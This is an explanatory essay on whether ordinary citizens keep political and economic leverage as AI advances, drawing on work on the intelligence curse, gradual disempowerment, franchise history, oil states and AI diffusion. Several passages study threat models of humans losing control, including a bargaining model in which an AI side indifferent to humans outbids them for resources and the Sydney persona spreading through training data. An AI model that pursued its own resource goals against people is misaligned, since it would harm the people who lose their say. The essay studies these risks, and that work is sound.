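# How citizens could keep or gain leverage as AI advances

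## What leverage do citizens hold, and how could advanced AI take it away?

Citizen leverage is the power of ordinary people to get what they demand from governments and firms, which stand to lose something if they refuse. A mayor who ignores voters may lose the next election, and a hospital that underpays its nurses may have to close wards when they leave. Several writers now fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will make such losses much smaller. If machines can do most of the work, they argue, governments and firms will have little reason to keep ordinary people educated, healthy or content. How justified this fear is depends on where leverage comes from.

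### The sources of leverage

Much of citizens' leverage comes from doing work that other people need. When a city's bus drivers strike, commuters are stranded and the council has a reason to negotiate. Work also gives people less visible leverage over the state through tax. A government that relies on taxes on wages loses money when people are too ill or too poorly educated to earn.

Governments also need cooperation in policing and war. A detective will struggle to solve a burglary if the neighbors won't say what they saw, and an order to clear a square of protesters fails if the officers refuse to carry it out.

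People can use votes and legal rights even when they aren't useful to anybody. A parent who is angry about a school closure can vote against the councillors responsible, and a tenant whose landlord keeps the deposit can go to court.

Citizens also have economic leverage. A shopper who dislikes one supermarket's prices can go to another, and a developer who wants someone's home must pay the owner for it.

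Finally, citizens have leverage because they can leave. A cook with a bullying boss can find another job, and a family can move out of a badly run town and pay its taxes elsewhere. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, gives the example of Silicon Valley firms that do their engineers' laundry. This service adds little to revenue, but it may stop an engineer from joining a competitor.

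These sources of leverage depend on one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit influence, which people exert on purpose by voting, striking or boycotting, from the implicit influence they have because economies and states can't run without them. A strike is explicit, but it works only because the employer relies on the strikers. An election result binds a government only if officials, judges and soldiers act on it. Boycotters need money to withhold, and most people get their money from wages. The paper puts consumer spending at around 70% of US national output, and the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, at around 60% for more than a century. Anything that removed the need for human work could therefore weaken forms of leverage that look unrelated to work.

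### The intelligence curse

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Drago and Laine argue that AGI would remove powerful actors' reason to invest in people, as oil does in some states. They call this the "intelligence curse."

Drago and Laine argue that large organizations look after people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power, by voting or by posing a threat to the regime. A state that builds schools gets engineers and businesses it can tax. A firm that offers paid family leave attracts better staff. Drago and Laine grant that Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth also led states to treat people better, but they think most accounts neglect the role of incentives.

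AGI then removes the first reason, starting with the most junior jobs in firms. Drago and Laine imagine a chief executive in 2030 who can buy an AI system that works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. Few firms would fire everybody at once. Most would hire fewer beginners, then none, and wait for a recession as an excuse for layoffs. As the systems improved, the cuts would spread up through middle management toward the executives. A firm that kept its staff out of loyalty would lose to competitors that didn't.

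Exceptionally talented people wouldn't keep their leverage for long. Today, a rich investor still needs gifted people, who are rare, hard to identify and often care more about their work than about money. But a buyer with enough computing power could copy an AI as capable as a brilliant researcher at will. Money would buy results more easily than ever, while people without money would lose the main leverage most of them have.

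Wages might fall a long way. Drago and Laine cite the researcher Matthew Barnett, who describes three ways this could happen. Abundant machine labor could make capital the scarce input, so that an extra worker adds little. Fixed inputs such as land could take a growing share of output. And AI can keep getting cheaper, even below the lowest wage a human could live on. Barnett guesses that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125.

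Governments would still raise revenue, but by taxing AI companies and the firms that use AI. They would increasingly depend on AI rents, which are income from AI beyond what it took to bring it into use, such as profits from scarce models or chips. That would make them resemble rentier states, which draw most of their money from a resource and little from taxing their people. Drago and Laine suggest a warning sign that the curse is taking hold, which is when the revenue of states in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, starts to look like that of oil producers. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD states.

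Wanting humans to do certain jobs may not be enough to keep those jobs funded. Drago and Laine argue that parents may well go on wanting human teachers, but a state that gains nothing from educated workers has no incentive to fund the schools. Firms also would not need the public as customers forever, because they could trade land, energy, computing power and robots among themselves and with the very rich.

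The second reason for looking after people is their effect on who holds power. Some oil-rich autocrats have built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would still have this fear. They also expect competition between states to put generous ones at a disadvantage, since a country that taxed its AI firms to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that didn't. They draw a parallel with metalworking. Bronze was scarce, so only a small warrior elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Power spread out again when whole infantries could be armed with iron.

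The curse is a claim about incentives, and Drago and Laine don't regard the outcome as fixed. They accept that AI may come into use slowly, because regulators, unions and skeptical managers can all delay it. They also propose remedies, from safety technology to stronger democratic institutions. Their case is strongest for autocracies, because a democracy would still hold elections after its tax base changed. For democracies, they have to argue that votes would gradually count for less if voters lacked economic power.

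### Gradual disempowerment

In the intelligence curse, the people who control the AI still win. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process, gradual disempowerment, in which even those people may lose. They argue that people lose influence step by step as the economy, culture and the state no longer depend on them. This doesn't require anyone to plan it or any AI system to rebel. Each system may do exactly what its operator asked while society as a whole moves away from what people want.

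In the economy, citizens' loss of leverage starts with wages and spending. Today people mostly produce things for other people, and their earnings let them steer production toward what they like. If AI does the work, they lose some of that influence. Firms would have strong reasons to replace workers. They can copy a trained AI system for the price of computing time, while a human expert takes years to train. They also owe minimum wages and social security contributions for people, and almost nothing comparable for software. The expectation of automation speeds up the shift, because few students or employers will pay for training in a skill that machines are about to take over.

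Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some can't afford necessities.

Every belief, custom and story has so far needed human minds to carry it, which limited the damage it could do. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on such material themselves, and many people already treat them as friends or partners. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the early example of "Sydney", a volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and unrelated companies' models would later adopt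 the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading, but it is a cultural pattern that survived partly because machines reproduce it easily.

In the state, three ties to citizens could loosen:

- Tax would come from AI profits, so the government would depend less on a skilled and productive population.
- Police and armies would rely less on human members, who can refuse orders and who come from the population they would have to suppress.
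- AI systems might draft and interpret law, and the law could become too complex for people to use without AI help.

Elections could continue while citizens lost leverage. Politicians would still nominally make the decisions, but they would take advice from AI systems on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three domains can harm each other through the same channels that might let the state restrain firms and public opinion restrain the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Solving the problem in one domain can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, its citizens can eat, but they then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The paper concludes that disempowerment could become permanent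 and plausibly end in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

Much of this is hard to test because no one has ever seen a society where citizens lack implicit influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this is also why people underrate that influence. Both they and Drago and Laine use rentier states as a stand-in for such a society. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest ways to watch for a loss of influence, such as tracking AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

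### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI has not reached AGI, but it is quickly getting better at paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on 240 freelance projects in fields from architecture to data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The agents got the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Within eight months, the best rate had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, helped by better tools and a second agent that criticized the first one's drafts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the company's newest public model.

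In software, agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human engineer around 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Agents do less well at whole jobs. The index leaves out projects that involve dealing with other people, and *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that its tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean the end of a profession. When the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Models are particularly weak at judgment. When the testing nonprofit METR asked models to design new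 AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The hopeful answers

People who expect citizens to keep their leverage dispute different steps in the pessimistic argument. A reader could accept one of the answers below and reject the rest.

| The pessimistic step | The hopeful answer |
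|---|---|
| States respect citizens because they need their work. | Political power has other roots, and these can outlast economic need. |
| AI will replace workers before institutions can respond. | Diffusion is slow enough to leave time for adjustment. |
| AI will leave people no work that matters. | Some human work will remain a bottleneck: growth will stall without it, however much of everything else there is. |
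| People will notice the loss when it is too late to act. | Workers and voters can use the leverage they have now to secure their position later. |
| Institutions that run on AI will outmatch any individual. | AI advisers can give everyone the kind of help that only the rich could buy. |
| People without economic weight can't press their demands. | AI can make it cheaper to find allies, bargain and enforce agreements. |
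| A few actors will control AI and the force it provides. | Developers can favor defensive and decentralized technology, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. |
| AI rents will bypass ordinary people. | Democratic states can tax that income, or own part of its source on their citizens' behalf. |
| Firms and governments will have no reason to court people. | They will still compete with one another for users and residents. |
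| Government by AI will drift out of citizens' reach. | Some leaders of AI companies expect AI to strengthen democracy. |

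## Does political power depend on being economically needed?

The pessimistic case rests on the claim that states gave ordinary people rights and services because they needed their work. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made this claim in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He argued that countries that educated their people and gave them a say ended up with stronger economies and armies, and that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because "they've needed us". If he is right, AI that can do all the work removes the reason for democracy. But if people got political power in some other way, they might keep it after the work is gone.

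### Why elites shared the vote

At the start of the nineteenth century, small and mostly wealthy groups dominated politics in nearly all Western countries. A century later most of these countries let all men vote. The rich had reason to oppose this, since poor voters would probably tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich agreed because they feared revolution, and the poor would not have believed a promise of redistribution without the vote.

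In their model, a rich elite starts with all the political power and faces a poor majority. In most years the poor can't organize a revolt, so the elite gives them nothing. Occasionally a revolt becomes possible. It would destroy part of the country's wealth, and the poor would seize the rest, leaving the rich with nothing. The elite can prevent it by handing over money now or by extending the vote, which lets the majority set taxes.

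Paying the poor now would cost the elite less than giving them the vote, but the poor know the payments will stop once the danger of revolt has passed. Suppose the most the elite can transfer is worth 1 unit a year to a poor person, who values the same income 10% less for each year it is delayed. The transfer is limited because the rich would move their wealth to avoid tax if rates rose too high. In a democracy the transfer arrives every year, which makes it worth 10 units in total. Without democracy it arrives this year and then only in years when revolt is possible. If that is one year in ten, the total is worth 1.9 units. A poor person who expects 5 units from a revolution would therefore turn down the money but accept the vote.

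A stronger labor movement can make the elite less likely to extend the vote. If the poor could revolt in eight years out of ten, the elite's promise of redistribution would be worth 8.2 units, which is enough to prevent a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

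Some of the British record fits this account. Years of riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots broke out again in London's Hyde Park a year before the Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927.

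Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, explain why an elite might extend the vote even if the poor pose no threat. When only a small elite can vote, politicians win elections by doing favors for the voters who might switch sides. The rest of the elite helps pay for these favors and gets none. In a larger electorate, each favor wins a smaller fraction of the votes, so politicians do better by promising things that everybody can use. Once such things become valuable enough, most of the elite gains from letting more people vote.

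Sanitation had become valuable in British cities. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32, and life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years. Disease also spread from poor districts to rich ones. Between 1790 and 1890, local government's share of public spending rose from 17% to 41%, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. But welfare spending fell from 2% of national output in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. This fits poorly with the idea that elites extended the vote to appease the poor with transfers, although transfers did grow after the 1890s. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolt may also have played a part, but historians disagree about how real the danger was. Prince Albert wrote that the revolution had "ended in smoke" when the Chartists, a mass movement for the vote, failed to bring off their great demonstration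 in 1848.

In both theories, the poor get the vote mainly because they could wreck the country or because the rich drink the same water and suffer under the same politicians, not because someone needs their labor. Labor does have a smaller role, as Lizzeri and Persico suggest that industrialists may have backed reform partly to get public schools and better-trained workers. Even so, the history is evidence against the strict version of Duvenaud's claim.

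AI could weaken these other sources of power too. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap drones to make revolt hopeless. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an extreme scenario in which elites cut their ties with everyone else and live in isolated palaces run by machines. These elites would have little reason to care about services they no longer share with the public, such as the city's drains.

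Much then depends on whether elites can take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that they can't, because excluding people becomes difficult once political parties have formed. If this holds, citizens could keep the vote long after losing the power that won it. But it didn't hold in France, which gave all men the vote in 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850 and had a coup in 1851.

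### What oil money does to democracy

Oil states offer a more direct test. If rulers answer to the public because they need it, governments that depend less on taxes because they have oil money should be less democratic. In a 2001 study of 113 states from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that states that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, including outside the Middle East. Ross suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, hand out favors and pay for stronger security forces.

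Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected to the method because countries with oil may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia, for instance, might have been an absolute monarchy even without oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, using data from as early as 1800. They looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. In 8 of them, democracy tended to decline as resource income grew. In 19 it tended to increase, and the other 26 had no clear pattern. Their statistical tests on a larger set of countries found no resource curse either.

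In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and concluded that the curse is real but recent. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, so more than half of the period covered offers little evidence about oil's effects. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries until governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s. One estimate puts the governments' share of the profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974.

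Between 1940 and 1980, countries with little or no oil became democracies at almost the same rate as oil producers, but after 1980 they did so at more than twice the rate. Andersen and Ross also point out that following oil states over time isn't enough without a comparison group. The oil states Haber and Menaldo studied became somewhat more democratic, but states without oil moved much further toward democracy.

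Oil income's estimated effect on democracy is modest. Andersen and Ross estimate that about $2,600 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the resource curse began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. The effect is also disputed. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect. In a 2013 review of the field, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross defends the narrower claim that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. That claim has the best support, but it concerns countries whose people already had little power.

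Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, asks why Norway and Botswana did well out of their resources when so many other countries didn't. Much of the answer for Norway is that it was a democracy before it found oil. All Norwegian adults had been able to vote since 1913, and the country didn't find its first big oil field until 1969. By then it had competing parties, independent courts and an honest civil service, so voters had a say in where the money went. In the Gulf monarchies, the money came while ruling families were still building their states, and no parliament was strong enough to claim it. Norway isn't a fluke, since Andersen and Ross note that oil has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. That is only an average, though, and oil-rich Venezuela slid into authoritarian rule despite having had elected governments from 1958.

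Rich democracies facing AI look more like Norway than like Saudi Arabia. Norway's success is good evidence that a democracy can handle a large income that doesn't come from its people's work. But Norwegians kept their jobs after the country found oil. The state still needed them as nurses, soldiers and taxpayers, and oil only added to what they produced. No country has yet tested what happens when the state has such an income and can also do without its people's work.

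### People who have power without working

Pensioners are a counterexample to the idea that power comes from work. Most of them produce little that a government could tax, yet politicians fear angering them. An article in The Political Quarterly describes how Britain protected pensions during two decades of disappointing economic performance and inadequate social investment. The Conservative governments of the time relied heavily on older voters. Nearly 70% of people over 70 voted Conservative in 2019, while 56% of those aged 18 to 24 voted Labour. Priests, too, have often held power without fighting or working. The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* raises them as a counterexample to its own formula that power is violence plus the ability to coordinate.

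Pessimists can fairly reply that pensioners live among people whom the state still needs. Workers pay for the pensions, and they put up with this partly because they have aging parents and expect to grow old themselves. A government that canceled pensions would infuriate workers as well as pensioners. The officials who count pensioners' votes and the police who protect their homes are also workers. Priests, similarly, had influence over farmers and soldiers, who were also needed. If AI did nearly all the work, almost everyone would be in the pensioners' position, but without a large group of needed people to support them.

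*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if wages vanished, income would go to the humans who owned the machines. It adds that the people who run governments and AI companies would keep their formal powers, and could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. This is a fair objection to the idea that all of humanity would lose power. But it gives little reason to think ordinary citizens would keep theirs, because the critique accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital and that power could become very concentrated.

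Duvenaud doubts that ownership would protect even the rich. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, but most of the new industrial wealth went to other people. Kings once held absolute power, but many became figureheads. Still, both groups lost out over generations and mostly kept their property, so the examples suggest a slow decline more than a sudden one.

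### A model of bargaining with AI

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses bargaining theory to work out how much being needed protects humans. In the model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the benchmark is how well off humans were before AI existed. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, humans bargain with whoever controls it. This version of the model is the most relevant to citizens.

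Suppose first that the AI side doesn't care about humans at all. Humans then have two sources of leverage. One is dependence, which is the fraction of its output that the AI side would lose without human help. The other is the damage humans could do if bargaining broke down, again as a fraction of what the AI side can produce. The condition for humans to stay above their starting point is roughly:

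**dependence + possible damage > the share of resources that humans need**

AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so humans need a smaller share of them to be as well off as before. In Mohseni's main example, resources become three times as productive, so humans need one third of them. The table applies the condition to four cases.

| Case | Dependence | Possible damage | Total | Can humans get more than 1/3? |
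|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could produce half its output alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| AI could produce 80% alone | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| AI could produce 80% alone, but humans can do damage | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes |
| AI needs nobody, and humans can do damage | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |

In the third case, the AI side would be better off if humans didn't exist, and it pays them only because they are dangerous. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the elite paid the poor for the same reason and stopped when the danger passed. Here the danger shrinks relative to output as AI improves. If humans can destroy 20 units of output, that is 20% of the total when AI produces 100 units, but only 2% when it produces 1,000.

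Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose that, in the first case, humans would lose half their earlier well-being if bargaining failed. An AI side with all the bargaining power would offer them just enough to leave them no worse off than if bargaining failed, about 13% of the resources. Humans would then be half as well off as before AI, even though half of AI's output depended on them. Mohseni ran the model with more than 16,000 random combinations of values. The condition for a good deal held in 62% of them, but humans who relied on leverage alone got a good deal in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

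Once AI no longer needs humans and they can't seriously damage it, humans stay above their starting point only if the AI side cares about them. Mohseni measures this care as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI side puts on human well-being relative to its own goals. In the same example, if the AI side has all the bargaining power, the weight must be at least 0.90 when AI gets 10 units of what it wants from the full stock of resources, and nearly 0.999 when it gets 1,000.

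The same reasoning applies to laws. A court order protects a tenant only if someone enforces it, and once people have lost their leverage, that will happen only if the enforcer cares about the tenant or has no choice. Norway's institutions constrained its government partly because Norwegians could still make trouble for a government that ignored them.

These results depend heavily on a few assumptions. If AI let humans produce ten times as much from the same resources, they would need only a tenth of those resources, and the second and fourth cases in the table would change from "no" to "yes". The finding that near-perfect care is needed depends on the AI side always having a use for more resources. If its wants were limited, much less care would be enough. Mohseni also assumes, without proving it, that more capable AI will depend less on humans and have more to threaten them with. If new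 jobs for people kept appearing, that dependence might never end. If AI could get what it wanted without taking anything people have, people would lose nothing by being ignored.

The result that may matter most for citizens is that leverage goes to those who control something AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. If several identical groups could do the work AI relies on, they will undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have had with no deal at all, however vital the work is. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% controls a scarce input and stays above its starting point, with no goodwill from the AI side, until AI could produce 92% of its output alone. The other 95% already depend on that goodwill when AI could produce half, and need a care weight of 0.81 to stay above their starting point.

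That gap comes from assuming that the majority bargains from a weaker position and has more to lose in a conflict. If the majority matched the elite on both counts, it would need no goodwill at the halfway point. Mohseni also notes that a coalition of suppliers that jointly controls the input is an exception to the undercutting. One example would be a trade union covering every technician who could repair a country's data centers.

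## Will AI spread slowly enough for citizens and institutions to adapt?

How long people remain hard to replace depends on both what AI can do and how fast organizations adopt it. A hospital that could buy an AI pharmacist still needs human pharmacists until it has tested the system, changed its routines and satisfied its regulator. If diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, takes decades, people will keep much of their economic leverage for that long. They will also have time to use elections, contracts and court cases to decide what AI is allowed to do.

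Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades, because a new capability has to go through many steps before it changes how people live. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean that AI will change little.

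### From laboratory to daily life

Narayanan and Kapoor divide this process into four stages, and a different factor limits the speed of each. The examples in the table come from a World Bank talk by Narayanan, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent methods that give AI new capabilities | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Computing costs, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
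| Developers turn capabilities into products | An AI code editor | Products have to be reliable, and much of the knowledge they need isn't written down |
| People start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Users must learn what the product is good for and change their habits |
| Organizations, laws and customs adapt | Extreme personalization | Many people have to agree on the changes |

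Narayanan and Kapoor think the stages after invention would hold back AI's effects even if laboratories produced new capabilities arbitrarily fast.

AI products take longest to build where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved with practice, but they needed more than two decades because developers couldn't let them practice freely on roads full of people. A developer's tests can also overstate how well a product works. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis.

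The last stage can take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little at first, and the benefits didn't appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently.

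### How much AI people use

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms whether they use AI. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, between 17% and 20% said they did, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Large firms are more likely to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year employed 32% of workers. By August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to data from the same survey in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*.

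Workers report more AI use than firms do. In November 2025, about 41% of people said they used generative AI for work (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Some workers presumably use chatbots without their employer counting it.

These levels are low for a technology that is supposed to replace most workers, but they have risen quickly. Allen reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. If a fifth of firms use AI now, nearly all of them would use it within three years at that rate. That rate probably won't last, because the keenest users adopt first. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users in about two months but took roughly another year to reach 200 million. The firm figures from before and after November 2025 also aren't directly comparable, because the Census Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services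 and now asks about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor care more about how long people use AI, and for what, than about how many people use it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours involved it. That averages 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. A majority of American doctors use AI, but many use it to transcribe their notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures predate AI agents that can finish a day's worth of programming on their own, so they are weak evidence of how intensively people use AI in late 2026.

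### Control at the point of use

If AI spreads slowly, employers will need workers for longer, and people will have more chances to decide how AI affects them. Narayanan and Kapoor's core thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) is that AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, and that people can intervene at many of the steps before then. Suppose a laboratory builds a model that can diagnose cancer. A regulator must approve it as a medical device, a hospital must buy it, and doctors must trust it enough to risk a malpractice suit. Any of them can refuse or set conditions. Citizens may have no influence in the laboratory, but they can lobby a legislature, sue a hospital or go to another doctor.

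Self-driving cars are the best example of this control. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies and find that the market rewarded safety. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, fell behind after regulators revoked its license, and was about to close when the essay appeared. Uber, known for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. US regulators set few detailed rules in advance, but companies knew they could lose their licenses. Aviation regulators similarly held AI to their existing safety standards.

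Rules can also speed up the spread of a technology. Small drones spread rapidly after the US aviation regulator set clear requirements in 2016. Institutions that can either approve or block a technology have a good deal of influence over how fast it spreads.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer social media as a counterexample. When a car hits someone, it's fairly clear which product failed, but researchers still can't agree on how much harm social media's feed algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Much of the harm the pessimists fear would be even harder to trace. If firms gradually stop hiring beginners, no school leaver can show a court which AI system kept her out of a career. Nor can a voter sue because politicians no longer need her taxes. Liability and licensing work well against dangerous products but do little to prevent a gradual loss of leverage.

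### Restricting AI or preparing for it

If people can control AI where it is used, governments have less reason to control who may build it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject "nonproliferation" policies, which keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licenses to build models or bans on open-weight ones. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. A free press, protection for whistleblowers and better defenses against hackers all strengthen resilience, and most such measures would help however AI develops.

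Their objection to nonproliferation matters for citizens' leverage. If only a few firms may offer advanced AI, their customers have fewer alternatives, and outside researchers can't examine the models properly. A flaw in one model would also affect everything built on it. In the 2000s, one worm after another could infect computers around the world because so many ran Microsoft Windows.

Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI will change the labor market slowly but thinks its dangers may justify stopping companies from selling some products. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it targets harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't doing the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking.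 A president's emergency order banning open-weight models in case terrorists use them would meet all three criteria.

They think such measures would have large downsides and achieve little. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the methods are widely known and open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. To hold back a dangerous capability for longer, a government would need to control what researchers publish and which models people can download. The United States tried something similar with encryption software. It restricted exports, proposed a way for the government to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back these restrictions,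 and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

For citizens, the strongest part of this argument concerns emergency powers, because a government that can act without its legislature has less need to listen to voters. But the essay also concedes that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, which weakens the case for relying on slow diffusion. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain staff before it can use AI, but a criminal who wants to break into its computers doesn't.

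Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that resilience needs many public bodies to cooperate, and that the US federal government is bad at this. They blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedures, and note that the government has done little even about measures that both sides of the AI debate support. Slow institutions have left American air traffic control with mid-twentieth-century technology. They may similarly delay AI's effects on jobs, but they would also delay the protections that citizens need.

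### What faster AI would change

AI has recently improved faster than most people expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. AI company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic.

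This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow effects even from fast progress. In 2025 they warned readers not to treat a disappointing model as support for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. They said one development would make them more likely to be wrong, which is recursive self-improvement, where AI repeatedly builds better AI. They thought researchers were nowhere near achieving it.

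By November 2026 there were signs that AI was speeding up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, is known for "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a year. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by then.

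All of them now expect that in 2027 AI will probably be good enough that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's estimate for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. The November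 update is a reason to take very fast progress seriously, but it relies heavily on METR's estimate for a single company, and 2027 could easily be the wrong year.

Even if AI could do all office work by the end of 2027, as forecast, and then spread four times as fast as electricity did, its full economic effect would still take about ten years to arrive. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this kind of reasoning, arguing that self-improvement will produce AI so capable that calculations about what it can't do will no longer apply.

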